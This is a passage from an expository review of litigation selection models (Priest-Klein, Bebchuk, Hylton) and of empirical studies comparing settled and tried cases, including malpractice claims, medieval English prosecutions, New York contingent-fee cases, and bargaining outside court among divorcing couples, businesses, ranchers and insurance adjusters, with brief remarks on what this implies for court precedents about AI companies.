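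*Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) illustrates this with a car crash on a road with a 30 mile-per-hour speed limit. Each side's estimate of the car's speed may be off by 5 miles per hour. If the driver was doing 50, she may believe it was 45 and the injured person may believe it was 55, but both know that she was speeding, so they settle. If she was doing exactly 30, she may believe it was 25 and he may believe it was 35, so each expects to win.

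Even close cases usually settle in this model, because a trial also requires the plaintiff to rate the plaintiff's chance of winning higher than the defendant does. For a dispute on the threshold, each side's prediction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and the chance that the plaintiff's exceeds the defendant's by more than 30 points is 0.7²/2, or about a quarter. About one dispute in twenty goes to trial at two standard deviations from the threshold, and fewer than one in a hundred at three.

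Priest and Klein assumed that both sides know where the threshold is, which suits a speed limit better than a standard of reasonable care. In *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, Lee and Klerman (2016) allow the parties' errors to include misreadings of the law as well as of the facts. If a vague standard produces larger errors, a wider band of conduct around the threshold will go to trial, because the band's width is proportional to σ. Decided cases would then be spread more widely around the threshold for reasonable care than around a speed limit.

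The model also omits clear cases that end in court without a real contest. A defendant who is sure to lose may not respond, and a judge may dismiss a hopeless claim. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* that settlement was most common at intermediate levels of predictability, and that courts decided more of both the clearest and the most uncertain cases. They warn that part of this pattern follows from how they measured uncertainty.

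### What the model implies about win rates

Many people remember Priest and Klein only for predicting that plaintiffs will win about half of all trials. Their original article contained several hypotheses, which they supported with graphs and simulations. Lee and Klerman separated these hypotheses and supplied the missing proofs. The most basic hypothesis is that tried cases are not a random or representative sample of all disputes, which Lee and Klerman proved for Priest and Klein's model and for a wider set of assumptions.

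An example shows how the two versions of the 50% prediction differ. Suppose courts hold a shop liable for any puddle left for more than 20 minutes, and the number of disputes rises in proportion to how long the puddle lay there, up to an hour, because a puddle that stays longer can trip more people. Out of 1,800 disputes, 200 would then involve puddles left for 20 minutes or less and 1,600 would involve puddles left for longer, so plaintiffs would win 89% if every dispute went to trial.

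For simplicity, assume that every dispute within a certain distance of the threshold goes to trial and the rest settle. If the distance is ten minutes, the shop wins 150 trials and the shopper wins 250. The trial win rate, the share of tried cases that the plaintiff wins, is 62.5%. If the distance is one minute, each side wins about 20 trials and the win rate is 51%.

Under what Lee and Klerman call the limit hypothesis, the trial win rate approaches 50% as the parties' errors shrink towards zero. They proved it for any smooth enough spread of disputes. Let g be the density of disputes, meaning how thickly they lie at each point on the line. Let Π(z) be the probability that a dispute z standard deviations from the threshold goes to trial. The trial win rate is

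∫₀^∞ Π(z)·g(T + σz) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z)·g(T + σz) dz.

The numerator counts the tried disputes above the threshold, and the denominator counts all tried disputes. As σ shrinks, g(T + σz) approaches g(T), which cancels out, leaving only Π. Since Π is symmetrical around the threshold, half of the trials lie on each side. The overall distribution of disputes therefore makes no difference in the limit, which is another hypothesis that Lee and Klerman proved.

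The bias hypothesis is that in the real world, where errors are not close to zero, the trial win rate will be nearer to 50% than the rate at which plaintiffs would win if every dispute went to trial. This is true in the puddle example, where the two rates are 62.5% and 89%. Lee and Klerman proved that the hypothesis is true whenever the errors are small enough. For larger errors, it depends on how the disputes are spread, and it is true, for instance, if they follow a bell curve.

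Their counterexample has two equal clusters of disputes, one just below the threshold and the other far above it. In the supermarket version, half the shops mopped up just in time and half left the floor wet all day. Plaintiffs would win 50% of these disputes if all went to trial. But the all-day cases settle, so nearly every trial concerns a shop that mopped up just in time, and the trial win rate can fall almost to zero. The clusters are symmetrical, so symmetry alone is not enough to move win rates towards 50%.

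All of this assumes that the plaintiff stands to gain exactly what the defendant stands to lose. Often one side has more at stake. A manufacturer that loses a lawsuit over a faulty product may also lose its reputation, or face other customers who use the ruling against it. A company that sues over a patent may lose the patent, and then it can't sue anyone else for infringing it. The unequal-stakes hypothesis is that the side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials. Lee and Klerman proved this too, in the limit of small errors.

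Suppose a loss costs the defendant J but a win is worth only α·J to the plaintiff. The condition for a trial becomes α·P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J. If α is one half and the right side is still 0.3, even a plaintiff who is certain of winning goes to trial only if the defendant puts her chances below 20%. Defendants who expect to lose pay to avoid a ruling. Large companies and insurers with many similar cases, which legal scholars call repeat players, often have more to lose than the plaintiff has to gain. If instead a win is worth much more to the plaintiff than a loss costs the defendant, she may refuse to settle even a case that both sides know she will win, and the limiting win rate is 100%.

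Priest and Klein also concluded that nobody could infer anything about the law, or about the judges and juries applying it, from the trial win rate. This is the only one of their hypotheses that fails outright. Klerman and Lee had already shown in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that selection usually weakens the effect of a change in the law on the win rate without removing it. The table shows what happens in the puddle example if courts become more lenient and raise the threshold from 20 minutes to 30.

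| Disputes that go to trial | Win rate with a 20-minute threshold | Win rate with a 30-minute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 88.9% | 75.0% |
| Those within 10 minutes of the threshold | 62.5% | 58.3% |
| Those within 1 minute of the threshold | 51.3% | 50.8% |

When all disputes go to trial, the more lenient law lowers the win rate by about 14 points. With a ten-minute band the drop is 4 points, which a researcher with enough cases could detect. With a one-minute band the change is too small to notice. The example also assumes that shops behave as before. If they mopped less often under the lenient law, there would be more disputes over long-lasting puddles, and the win rate might not fall at all.

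The dispute over this hypothesis is therefore largely about how narrow the band is in practice. Priest and Klein thought it was very narrow, because they too counted every case that didn't reach trial as a settlement. Klerman and Lee use the lower settlement rate of about two-thirds and conclude that real litigation is far from the limit. They also fault Priest and Klein for estimating that a settlement saves one-third of the judgment, the usual share that a plaintiff's lawyer takes. Under a simple contingency fee, the plaintiff pays that share whether she settles or wins at trial.

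### When one side knows more

Critics have asked why the two sides don't talk to each other. If the shopper learned that the shop put her chances at 30% and had honest reasons for doing so, she might lower her own estimate. Robert Aumann published a proof in 1976 that two rational people who start from the same beliefs and learn each other's conclusions cannot go on disagreeing. Lee and Klerman reply that the shop has no obvious reason to reveal its true estimate, and the shopper knows it would benefit if she thought her case was hopeless.

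In the 1980s, economists modeled the problem by assuming that one side knows more than the other. The supermarket has the cleaning records and camera footage, while the shopper may remember little except the fall. In the usual version, which Lucian Bebchuk published in 1984, the side that knows less makes a single offer, and the other side accepts it or goes to trial.

Suppose half of all defendants would lose at trial with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. Each defendant knows which group it belongs to, but the plaintiff doesn't. The judgment J is 100, a trial costs each side 10, and settling costs nothing. A defendant with a 0.8 chance of losing expects to pay 80 in damages and 10 in trial costs, so it will pay up to 90 to settle. A defendant with a 0.2 chance of losing will pay up to 30.

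If the plaintiff asks for 30, every defendant accepts. If she asks for 90, the weak defendants accept and the strong ones refuse. She expects to win 20 at trial from each strong defendant, less her costs of 10, so on average she gets half of 90 plus half of 10, which is 50. If she asks for an amount between 30 and 90, the strong defendants still refuse and she gets less from the weak ones. If she asks for more than 90, everyone refuses and she expects 50 less her costs, or 40. So she does best by asking for 90.

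Only defendants with strong cases go to trial, and plaintiffs win 20% of those trials. Plaintiffs would have won 80% of the disputes that settled, and 50% of all disputes if every one had gone to trial. Someone who looked only at the trials would think that plaintiffs mostly bring weak cases.

The result reverses if plaintiffs have the better information. Suppose the mix of disputes is the same as before, with half the plaintiffs having a 0.8 chance of winning and half a 0.2 chance, but the defendant makes the offer. Strong plaintiffs won't take less than 70, and weak ones will take 10. If the defendant offers 70, everyone accepts and it pays 70 per case. If it offers 10, it pays 10 to each weak plaintiff and expects to lose 90, including its costs, in each trial against a strong one, for an average of 50 per case. It therefore offers 10, and only the strong plaintiffs go to trial, where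 they win 80% of the time.

Other numbers produce different win rates at trial. If the two groups of defendants would lose with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, the plaintiff's best offer is 100 and she wins 60% of the trials, though she would have won 75% of all disputes. Shavell (1996) proved the claim in his title, *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*. He also showed that, whatever the win rate at trial, the settled cases could have had any other win rate if tried. He concluded that 50% is not a central tendency in theory or in fact.

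When Bebchuk's model has many kinds of defendant instead of two, defendants whose chance of losing is above a cutoff settle, and the rest go to trial. The tried cases therefore include those that most clearly favour the defendant, such as a case against a shop that mopped up within seconds. Such cases would rarely go to trial in Priest and Klein's model. In Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde's model, the side with more information makes the offer. There is no sharp cutoff, but a case is still more likely to go to trial the more it favours that side.

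The single offer is a strong assumption. Once the strong defendants have refused to pay 90, the plaintiff knows who they are, and both sides would do better to settle for 20 than to go to trial. But if weak defendants expected a lower second offer, they would refuse the first one too.

Hylton (2000), in *An Asymmetric Information Model of Litigation*, starts earlier, with the defendant's decision whether to take care. In his model, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The defendant knows whether it was careless, but the plaintiff doesn't, and courts sometimes get it wrong. This time the defendant makes the settlement offer. A careless defendant can either offer a generous amount or offer as little as a careful one would, hoping the plaintiff will think it was careful.

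In Hylton's model, trials happen only if some people take due care and others don't. If everyone is careful, plaintiffs know it and accept low settlement offers. If everyone is careless, defendants can't pass for careful by making low offers, because plaintiffs would reject them and go to trial. The absence of trials in an area of conduct could therefore mean either that everyone meets the legal standard or that no one does.

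When some defendants were careless and others careful, most of the careless ones settle and most of the careful ones don't. For example, suppose half of the defendants were careless, courts err in one case in ten whether or not the defendant was careless, J is 100 and a trial costs each side 15. Under Hylton's formulas, careful defendants offer nothing, while about 93% of careless defendants pay 75 to settle and the other 7% offer nothing. Plaintiffs who receive no offer drop about 29% of those cases and take the rest to trial.

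In fifteen out of sixteen trials, the defendant was careful. Plaintiffs win 15% of the trials, and five-eighths of those wins are mistakes, in which the court holds a careful defendant liable, even though courts are right nine times out of ten. So few defendants at trial are careless that wrongful findings of liability outnumber correct ones. Hylton notes that settlement exaggerates the tendency towards wrongful findings of liability in an otherwise functioning system. These numbers depend on the invented error rate, but they are a reason to worry about using findings of liability as examples of carelessness.

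Hylton concludes that plaintiffs will usually win fewer than half of trials if defendants know more than plaintiffs and courts err equally often in each direction. The exception is when the sums are small and most defendants are careless.

### Where the tried cases lie

Neither set of assumptions fits most disputes exactly. In Klerman, Lee and Liu's example, an employee sues over discrimination. She knows more about how her supervisor treated her, and the company knows more about how her work compared with her coworkers'. Each side can also find out some of what the other knows, so their estimates will tend to move together. Klerman, Lee and Liu's model keeps Priest and Klein's line of conduct and two noisy estimates, and adds explicit rules for bargaining.

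In most versions of Klerman and colleagues' model, close cases still go to trial more often than extreme ones. The prediction of a 50% win rate is less reliable because it depends more on how the two sides bargain. If one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can settle nearly all the cases it is likely to lose, so the trials are mostly cases that slightly favour that side. Klerman and colleagues also tried a procedure in which each side secretly submits a figure, and the case settles at the average if the defendant's figure is at least as high as the plaintiff's. The win rate can be 50% if the two sides have equal costs and bargain equally hard, but it may be far from 50% if one side bargains more aggressively.

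Changing the bargaining assumptions can reverse which cases are tried. *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) models disputes in which each side has its own private information. In this model, when trials are cheap, middling cases are more likely to settle and extreme cases go to court. According to Klerman and colleagues, a version adapted to disputes about liability still gives a trial win rate of 50%, because the cases that strongly favour plaintiffs balance those that strongly favour defendants. So a 50% win rate doesn't establish that the tried cases were close.

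In nearly all of these models, the cases that reach trial are not a random sample of disputes. Klerman and Lee know of only one exception, a model that Eric Helland and colleagues discussed in 2018. The models differ on whether the tried cases gather around the threshold, lie on the side of the better-informed party, or come from both extremes. The result depends on who has the information, who makes the settlement offers, what a trial costs, and what else each side stands to lose. The court's decision may not record any of these.

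Suppose someone finds that supermarkets won 80 of the last 100 trials over puddles. Courts may be lenient towards shops. Or shops with more at stake may have settled the cases they expected to lose, so most trials involved shops that had been just careful enough to meet the standard. Or each shop may have known from its own cameras whether it had been careless, in which case the trials would include many shops that had done nothing wrong. Each explanation implies something different about how shops usually behave, and only the first suggests that the standard is lenient.

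Reading the facts of each case helps, because a ruling about a puddle left for 25 minutes is evidence of how the law treats such puddles, however the case came to court. If Priest and Klein are right, these rulings should fall on both sides of the legal threshold and help locate it, but they will leave out conduct that everyone agrees is fine or terrible. If defendants know more than plaintiffs, there will be many rulings on acceptable conduct and few on unacceptable conduct. The threshold could then lie well beyond the worst conduct any court has excused, with no rulings in between to show where.

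A company that runs an AI system would often be better informed than the person suing, since it can hold the logs of what the system did. It may also have more at stake, since one ruling can apply to millions of other users. Under the models, both differences would lead the company to settle the cases in which its system behaved worst. Developers would then find many precedents about AI conduct that courts accept, but few about the conduct they most need to avoid.

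## Comparisons of settled and tried cases

If the models are right, a company that knows its own faults will tend to settle the cases it deserves to lose. This is hard to check because a settlement usually prevents anyone from finding out how the case would have ended at trial. The terms are normally secret, and a court file may not show whether the plaintiff received money or gave up. Klerman and Lee therefore found few studies that compare settled and tried cases directly. Those studies rely on insurers' files, medieval court rolls and confidential reports by New York lawyers.

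### Malpractice claims

Insurers keep a file on every claim, including those that never reach court. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,452 closed claims randomly sampled from five American insurers. Doctors from the relevant specialties spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. They decided whether the patient had suffered harm, then rated from 1 to 6 how strongly the evidence suggested that a medical error had caused it. A rating of 4 or more counted as an error.

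The reviewers judged 1,404 claims that involved an injury and found no error in 515 of them (37%). Patients received money in 73% of the claims with an error and 28% of those without one. *What We Know About Malpractice Settlements* draws a similar conclusion from two decades of research, which found that weak claims fared worst in settlement and claims that could have gone either way did better. It criticises commentators for relying on a single Harvard study from 1996, which found that merit made no difference.

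Juries or judges gave verdicts in 23% of the claims without an error, compared with 10% of the claims with one. As a result, 56% of the tried claims involved no error, compared with 33% of those that ended without a trial.

Someone who knew only the verdicts would get a worse picture still. Plaintiffs won 21% of the trials, which might suggest that about four in five claims had no merit, more than twice the reviewers' figure. The verdicts are also doubtful as examples of good and bad medicine. Defendants won 158 of the trials that the reviewers could classify, and the reviewers had found an error in 52 of these, or a third. The plaintiffs' victories matched the reviews better. Only 11 of 50 involved no error, a much smaller share than the five-eighths in the invented example based on Hylton's model. (Elsewhere the article counts 45 plaintiff verdicts instead of 50.)

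Some of these mismatches may not be mistakes by the court. The reviewers were looking for medical error, such as choosing the wrong treatment, and a careful doctor can make an error without being negligent. Studdert and Mello (2007), in *When Tort Resolutions Are "Wrong"*, analysed the same files and found that payment was more likely to conflict with merit when the reviewers thought the question of error was a close call.

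Reviewers also disagreed with each other about whether there had been an error. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, pairs of reviewers scored 0.63 overall, 0.80 for surgery and only 0.42 for missed or delayed diagnoses.

A more serious problem is that the reviewers could see how each claim had ended. They had instructions to ignore the outcome, but Studdert and colleagues acknowledge that knowing it may have made the reviewers more likely to find errors in claims that led to a payment. Since plaintiffs lost most trials, this bias would make the tried claims look weaker than they were.

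The article's figures allow a rough comparison of tried and untried claims with the same result. Among claims that brought a payment, reviewers found an error in 78% of those that went to trial and 82% of the rest. Among claims that brought nothing, the shares were 33% and 41%. Most of the difference between tried and untried claims disappears in this comparison. Hindsight among the reviewers could explain this, but so could insurers and juries mostly paying the right people.

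### Verdicts on settled crimes

Klerman's *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation* identifies a period when courts gave verdicts on settled cases. In thirteenth-century England, the victim of a crime or a relative could prosecute privately, and many then settled. From 1239, judges usually sent the accused to a jury even after a settlement. Jurors were local men who were expected to know the facts already, so they could reach a verdict without hearing from the prosecutor. The policy was unannounced, and for about a decade many defendants probably settled without realising that they might still face trial.

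In a Bedfordshire case from 1247, John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him, then told the court he didn't want to prosecute. The jurors reported that the two sides had settled, and that John had caught the men fishing without permission and Ivo had struck him on the head with a hatchet. The men had then taken him to Ivo's house in the next county, planted a blanket and some linen on him, and handed him to the sheriff as a thief. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks, which Klerman puts at about $40,000 in 2011 money.

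Klerman compared the verdicts from 1239 to 1263. Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of the settled cases and 37% of those the prosecutor took to trial. They found the defendant innocent in 10% of the settled cases and 33% of the tried ones. The rest were partial verdicts, such as guilty of a beating but not of a theft. Klerman and Lee swap the 82% and 37% in their review, which makes the tried cases look stronger.

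Both sets of records also include cases that the accuser seems to have dropped. The table compares the two sets, counting a malpractice claim as settled if the patient received money without a trial. Its malpractice percentages come from recombining the article's published counts.

| How the case ended | Malpractice claims with a medical error | Medieval defendants guilty as charged |
|---|---|---|
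| Settled | 82% of 748 | 82% of 60 |
| Tried | 44% of 208 | 37% of 123 |
| Dropped, or closed without payment or trial | 41% of 448 | 21% of 57 |

The two 82% figures match by coincidence, since medical errors and medieval crimes have little in common. But in both settings, the strongest cases mostly settled. The malpractice claims that went to trial looked much more like the ones that ended without payment.

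Both of the models' explanations fit these results. The defendant plausibly had more at stake in each setting. A doctor who loses a trial may lose patients as well as money, while a convicted medieval defendant paid a fine to the king from which the accuser got nothing. The defendant also probably knew more about what had happened or, in the medieval cases, about what the jurors thought. Klerman concludes that the results are consistent with both Priest and Klein's model and the models in which one side has better information.

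The medieval records have large gaps. Of 128 cases known to have settled, 68 have no recorded verdict. If all of those defendants were innocent, the share of settled defendants who were guilty as charged falls to 38% and the difference from the tried cases disappears. Klerman thinks this unlikely, because clerks regularly recorded innocent verdicts in dropped cases. In another 100 cases, the records don't show whether the accuser settled or gave up.

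The jurors, like the malpractice reviewers, knew how the case had ended, and may have taken a settlement as a sign of guilt. Klerman replies that this inference would make sense only if guilty people were more likely to settle. The inference also wouldn't explain why partial verdicts were more common in the tried cases. Historians of the period would expect jurors to protect a defendant who had already made peace with his accuser. These are good reasons to think some of the difference is real, though they don't show how much.

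### Settlements and awards in New York

Since 1957, most New York City lawyers who work for a share of the winnings have had to file a "closing statement" at the end of each case. It records whether the client settled, won or lost a judgment, or abandoned the claim, and how much was paid. The statements are confidential, so Helland, Klerman and colleagues (2017) needed a court order to study those from 2004 to 2013 for *Contingent Fee Litigation in New York City*. They found that 84% of cases settled and that judges ended very few by ruling on a motion. After allowing for the risk of losing at trial, they found little difference between what plaintiffs received from settlements and from judgments.

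Helland, Klerman and Lee (2018), in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, compared settlements with damages awarded at trial, after multiplying the awards by the overall chance that a plaintiff would win at trial. For example, if plaintiffs won half of all trials, an award of $200,000 would count as $100,000. The settlements and adjusted awards were spread out in much the same way. If mostly weak cases had gone to trial, the adjusted awards should have been lower than the settlements, but they weren't.

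Helland and colleagues say that selection effects may be small or absent, and their simple model without such effects fits the data. But they also show that more general versions of the standard models can also fit the data, so selection could occur without showing up in the amounts.

A similar test on the malpractice files gives a different result. Plaintiffs won 21% of trials and the average award to a winner was $799,365, so the average across all trials was about $168,000. Patients who received money without a trial got an average of $462,099. Even counting claims that closed with no payment, the average without a trial was about $280,000. The New York match therefore doesn't extend to every kind of injury claim.

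The amount paid is also an imperfect guide to how a defendant behaved. A plaintiff with a $500,000 injury and a one-in-five chance of winning has a claim worth $100,000 on average, the same as a plaintiff with a $100,000 injury who is certain to win. If all the first kind went to trial and all the second kind settled, the adjusted awards would equal the settlements. Yet every defendant who settled would have been liable, compared with one in five of those who went to trial. The New York figures are therefore better evidence that trials and settlements are worth similar amounts than that the defendants behaved similarly.

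Even the finding about value may not hold elsewhere. Klerman and Lee contrast it with a 1999 study by Leandra Lederman, who found that cases in the US Tax Court were more likely to go to trial when more money was at stake.

### Win rates in court records

Most researchers have only public court records, which show who won the trials but not who deserved to win the settled cases, so they have to test the models indirectly by looking for patterns in win rates. Theodore Eisenberg did this in 1990 with American federal cases. According to *Does the Priest and Klein Model Travel?* (Chang and Hubbard 2018), he checked whether win rates varied across districts and types of case as they would if each trial were a fair coin toss. The win rates didn't fit that pattern, and he rejected the prediction that plaintiffs win half of trials.

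Nearly every later study has also found win rates other than 50%. This is weak evidence against Priest and Klein, whose prediction of 50% depended on equal stakes and very small errors, and even weaker evidence against selection in general.

If settlement removes the clear cases, plaintiffs' win rates should be closest to 50% where trials are rarest. Joel Waldfogel tested this in 1995 by grouping federal cases by judge and type of case, and found roughly this pattern. Plaintiffs won about half of trials where the trial rate was around 10%. In types of case that seldom settled, they won either nearly all or very few. In a 1998 study, he found that win rates also moved towards 50% between the early and late stages of litigation. If one side had much better information, the rates should have moved towards an extreme.

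Waldfogel's results suggest that the selection of cases for trial can bias win rates in either direction. A win rate near 50% makes defendants look better than they are in a field where most plaintiffs have good cases, and worse than they are where most have poor ones. Someone who saw only the win rate would not know which way to adjust it.

In a 1996 study of why win rates depart from 50%, Daniel Kessler, Thomas Meites and Geoffrey Miller found that plaintiffs won 3.8 percentage points less often when the defendant had more at stake, according to Klerman and Lee. Priest and Klein had predicted an effect in this direction, but the result was only borderline statistically significant. Most of the other explanations tested had clearer effects, including unequal information and disputes about the size of the damages rather than who was to blame. Studies like this usually have to guess what is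 at stake from the type of case, for instance by assuming that doctors worry about their reputations, so they may miss a stronger effect.

There is also some evidence that win rates partly reflect the underlying disputes. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected people who lose their jobs in a recession to bring weaker discrimination claims, because having more trouble finding new work gives them more reason to sue. Plaintiffs did win a smaller share of trials in recessions. If selection were as strong as Priest and Klein believed, the win rate should have stayed the same.

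Almost all of this research used American records. Chang and Hubbard ran similar tests on 476,709 civil cases from Taiwan, where the parties settled only 24% of cases and had no American-style right to demand each other's documents. Plaintiffs won at least part of what they asked for in about 85% of the cases that courts decided. Many of these were routine suits over unpaid debts, so they also ran the tests without the debt suits.

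Chang and Hubbard sorted the cases by type, court, procedure and year, and found that win rates were closer to 50% in groups with more settlements. The effect was small. When they excluded debt cases, a settlement rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with a win rate about 1.2 points closer to 50%. They detected no effect among cases worth more than $75,000. They read the results as qualified support for Priest and Klein, and as evidence against models in which only one side has private information.

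They also tested whether win rates were further from 50% in injury cases, where the defendant is likely to know more than the plaintiff, than in cases such as contract disputes. Win rates in injury cases were further from 50%, but the result reversed when a partial win counted as half a win instead of a whole one.

These tests may be unable to settle which model is right. According to Chang and Hubbard, Gelbach showed that the main models all fit within one general framework, so changing assumptions about things nobody has measured can make almost any pattern of settlements and wins consistent with Priest and Klein. Chang and Hubbard responded by fixing their assumptions in advance, including that cases range in strength from hopeless to certain. This makes the test stricter, but its result still depends on whether those assumptions are correct.

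### From one field to another

The evidence for selection itself is strong. The main exception is the New York study, which compares amounts of money, not what defendants did. Klerman and Lee also find the case for selection strong after reviewing the wider literature, although they find the evidence for the 50% prediction weak and partly negative.

There is less evidence about the direction of the distortion. In the two studies that compare fault directly, tried cases were weaker than settled ones. But the defendants in both studies probably knew more and had more to lose than the plaintiffs, so the studies can't show what happens when the reverse is true. Waldfogel's results suggest the opposite distortion in some fields, but this evidence is indirect because nobody assessed the settled cases.

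Even within malpractice, the right way to correct a figure from tried cases depends on the question. In the direct comparisons, defendants who settled were about twice as likely to be at fault as those who went to trial, but that ratio does not apply to every group of claims. Reviewers found an error in 44% of tried claims, compared with 82% of claims paid without a trial, 41% of claims closed with neither a payment nor a trial, and 63% of all claims. None of these figures covers patients who never made a claim, who were the great majority of the victims in the New York hospital study.

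AI companies, like the malpractice defendants, will often know more than the people suing them and have more to lose. It is reasonable to guess that they too will settle many of the cases in which they were at fault, but no study of doctors can show how many. To find out, researchers would need a random sample of closed claims that includes settled ones, like the sample the five malpractice insurers provided. They would also need to hide each claim's outcome from the expert reviewers, which the malpractice study did not do.

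## Field studies of settlement and of conduct outside court

The main reply to the objection that court cases are rare and unrepresentative is that a few decisions can govern a great deal of conduct, because people plan and bargain in expectation of them. A supermarket manager who hears that a rival lost a lawsuit can order more inspections without going to court. An insurer can settle a hundred claims by estimating what a court would probably award. Counting court decisions may therefore be a poor way to measure how much conduct the law governs.

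The reply can also explain why some cases are missing from the court record. Two sides who agree about the likely verdict usually settle, so clear cases may be absent because the law already governs them. To find out whether it does, researchers have studied how manufacturers, insurance adjusters and cattle ranchers behave outside court, with mixed results.

### Bargaining in the shadow of the law

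The reply that law also shapes out-of-court settlements takes its usual name from Mnookin and Kornhauser's 1979 article on divorce, *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*. They estimated that probably fewer than 10% of divorcing couples brought a contested issue to court. Judges mostly approved what the other couples had agreed. In an English study they cite, courts changed where the child lived in only 0.6% of uncontested cases.

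Law still matters to these couples, even if no judge ever applies it to them, because it determines what each spouse will get if the talks fail. Suppose the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. Neither parent would accept a deal that seemed worse than this, but they might both prefer a different one. A father who wanted more time could offer money for it, and a mother who found full custody a burden might gladly agree.

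Actual custody law was much vaguer. Courts asked what was in "the best interests of the child", and Mnookin and Kornhauser thought the winner was usually very hard to predict. Under a standard like this, the bargain depends partly on how each parent feels about risk. Suppose a trial is a coin toss for all of the child's time. A mother who dreads losing might accept a guaranteed 35%, while a father who doesn't mind the gamble insists on at least half. Every deal that both prefer to a trial then gives her half or less, although the law treats them equally. A father who doesn't even want custody may threaten to fight for it to get her to accept less money. The spouse who can better afford a long dispute also has an advantage.

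Settlements under a vague standard therefore depend on the parties' willingness to take risks and their money, as well as on the law. Mnookin and Kornhauser listed influences on these bargains but did not offer a complete theory, and they said that no existing theory could confidently predict how a change in the law would alter the bargains. Mnookin (1985) nevertheless held in *Divorce Bargaining* that the legal system's main effect is on the many couples who settle. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, which draws on interviews with a small sample of divorced people, treats the extent of that effect as an open question and examines whether it depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information.

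Stronger evidence comes from changes in divorce law. At different times, American states began letting one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Stevenson and Wolfers, who borrowed the title *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, used these differences in timing to study the effects of the reforms. They found a large and statistically significant fall in the number of women who died by suicide after the reforms. The option of leaving may have given abused spouses more power even in marriages that continued.

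This is good evidence that law can affect people who never contest anything in court. But the reforms created a right that was easy to state and understand, and a standard known through scattered judgments may have less influence.

### Businesses and neighbours who ignore the law

*Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) examines businesses, which one might expect to bargain with the law in mind more than anyone else. It draws on 68 interviews with business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin. Macaulay called the study preliminary and warned that the sample might be biased because 17 of the companies made machinery.

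Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order for a thousand widgets owes the seller its expenses so far and its lost profit. Macaulay asked ten purchasing agents about this, and all expected to cancel freely and pay at most for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept such cancellations. Seven people told him that their firms regularly used a type of supply contract that was probably unenforceable in Wisconsin. None thought this mattered, although three were company lawyers who knew the law. One purchasing agent said, "You don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do business again.

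Firms mostly kept their word for reasons other than the threat of a lawsuit. Sellers wanted repeat orders, purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers, and some buyers sent report cards to the supplier's top management. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for 25 years.

The parties tended to use the law once these pressures had failed. Macaulay thought that the most common business contract case in the appeal courts was a dealer's lawsuit against a manufacturer for ending its franchise, when there was no relationship left to protect. His colleague Lawrence Friedman found that the contract cases in Wisconsin's supreme court tended to come from marginal businesses and family disputes, not important commercial transactions. An AI system that learned commercial conduct from such opinions would learn mainly about people who no longer expected to deal with each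 other.

Macaulay did acknowledge that a firm's legal position could influence a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it, because demanding a right is different from begging for a favour.

Ellickson (1986), in *Of Coase and Cattle*, found even less influence in Shasta County, California. The study, which became part of his 1991 book *Order without Law*, tested the economist Ronald Coase's example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's crops. Coase argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the two would reach the same efficient arrangement whichever of them the law favoured.

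Most of Shasta County was "open range", where cattle owners were generally not liable for accidental damage to land without a proper fence. In "closed range" they were liable even if they had been careful. The county had closed parts of the range dozens of times since 1945, so Ellickson could see what difference the law made. He did 73 interviews, 28 of them with landowners, and checked what people told him against court records and aerial photographs.

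Changing the law made no apparent difference to the fences between ranches and farms, though the neighbours had not bargained around it. Most ranchers believed that an owner should keep his cattle off other people's grass, whichever kind of range it was. Victims were supposed to overlook small losses, telephone the owner and help him catch the animal. One man who lost hay worth $300 to $500 refused replacement hay, partly because he preferred to have the neighbour in his debt. Owners who let their cattle stray too often faced gossip or other retaliation first, and lawsuits only as a last resort.

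Of the 25 landowners Ellickson asked, 21 knew which kind of range they lived in. But nobody he met, including judges and lawyers, had a complete working knowledge of the rules. Learning and enforcing the law cost too much for disputes this small.

Ellickson's sample was small, and he deliberately sought out people who had been involved in cattle disputes or local politics. *Beastly Neighbors*, a review of his book, notes that Ellickson sometimes acknowledges that law affects informal norms. Karsten, in *Cows in the Corn, Pigs in the Garden*, objects that Coase and Ellickson both rely on a flawed model of people as rational economic actors. The Shasta findings seem least likely to apply to strangers. Ranchers shared water supplies and a volunteer fire department, and most expected to be neighbours for years. Two drivers who collide usually don't meet again, so they have more reason to rely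 on the law or on someone who applies it for them.

### Insurance adjusters

The person who settles a claim is usually an insurance adjuster, an employee who investigates claims and negotiates payments. In *Settled out of Court*, first published in 1970, Ross (1980) argues that settlement, not trial, is the main institution of law in action. Ross interviewed 67 adjusters and analysed closed claims files.

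Ross found that adjusters relied on simple presumptions drawn from traffic rules. They presumed that a driver who ran into the back of another car, or who turned left across oncoming traffic, was at fault. In theory, an adjuster must decide whether the driver took reasonable care, which may depend on the weather, the traffic and what the driver could see. The presumptions were quicker to apply, and adjusters could defend them to a supervisor.

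In a study of claims files from sixteen car insurers, organised by the US Department of Transportation, only 1% of the people who had received a payment had obtained a verdict. For nearly everyone else, the adjuster's view was what mattered. Baker (2005), in *Liability Insurance as Tort Regulation*, finds that insurance staff turn complex law into rules of thumb, which makes individual fault matter less in the system. James and Thornton, in *The Impact of Insurance on the Law of Torts*, had already argued that insurers' practices were, realistically, as much rules of law as court rulings were.

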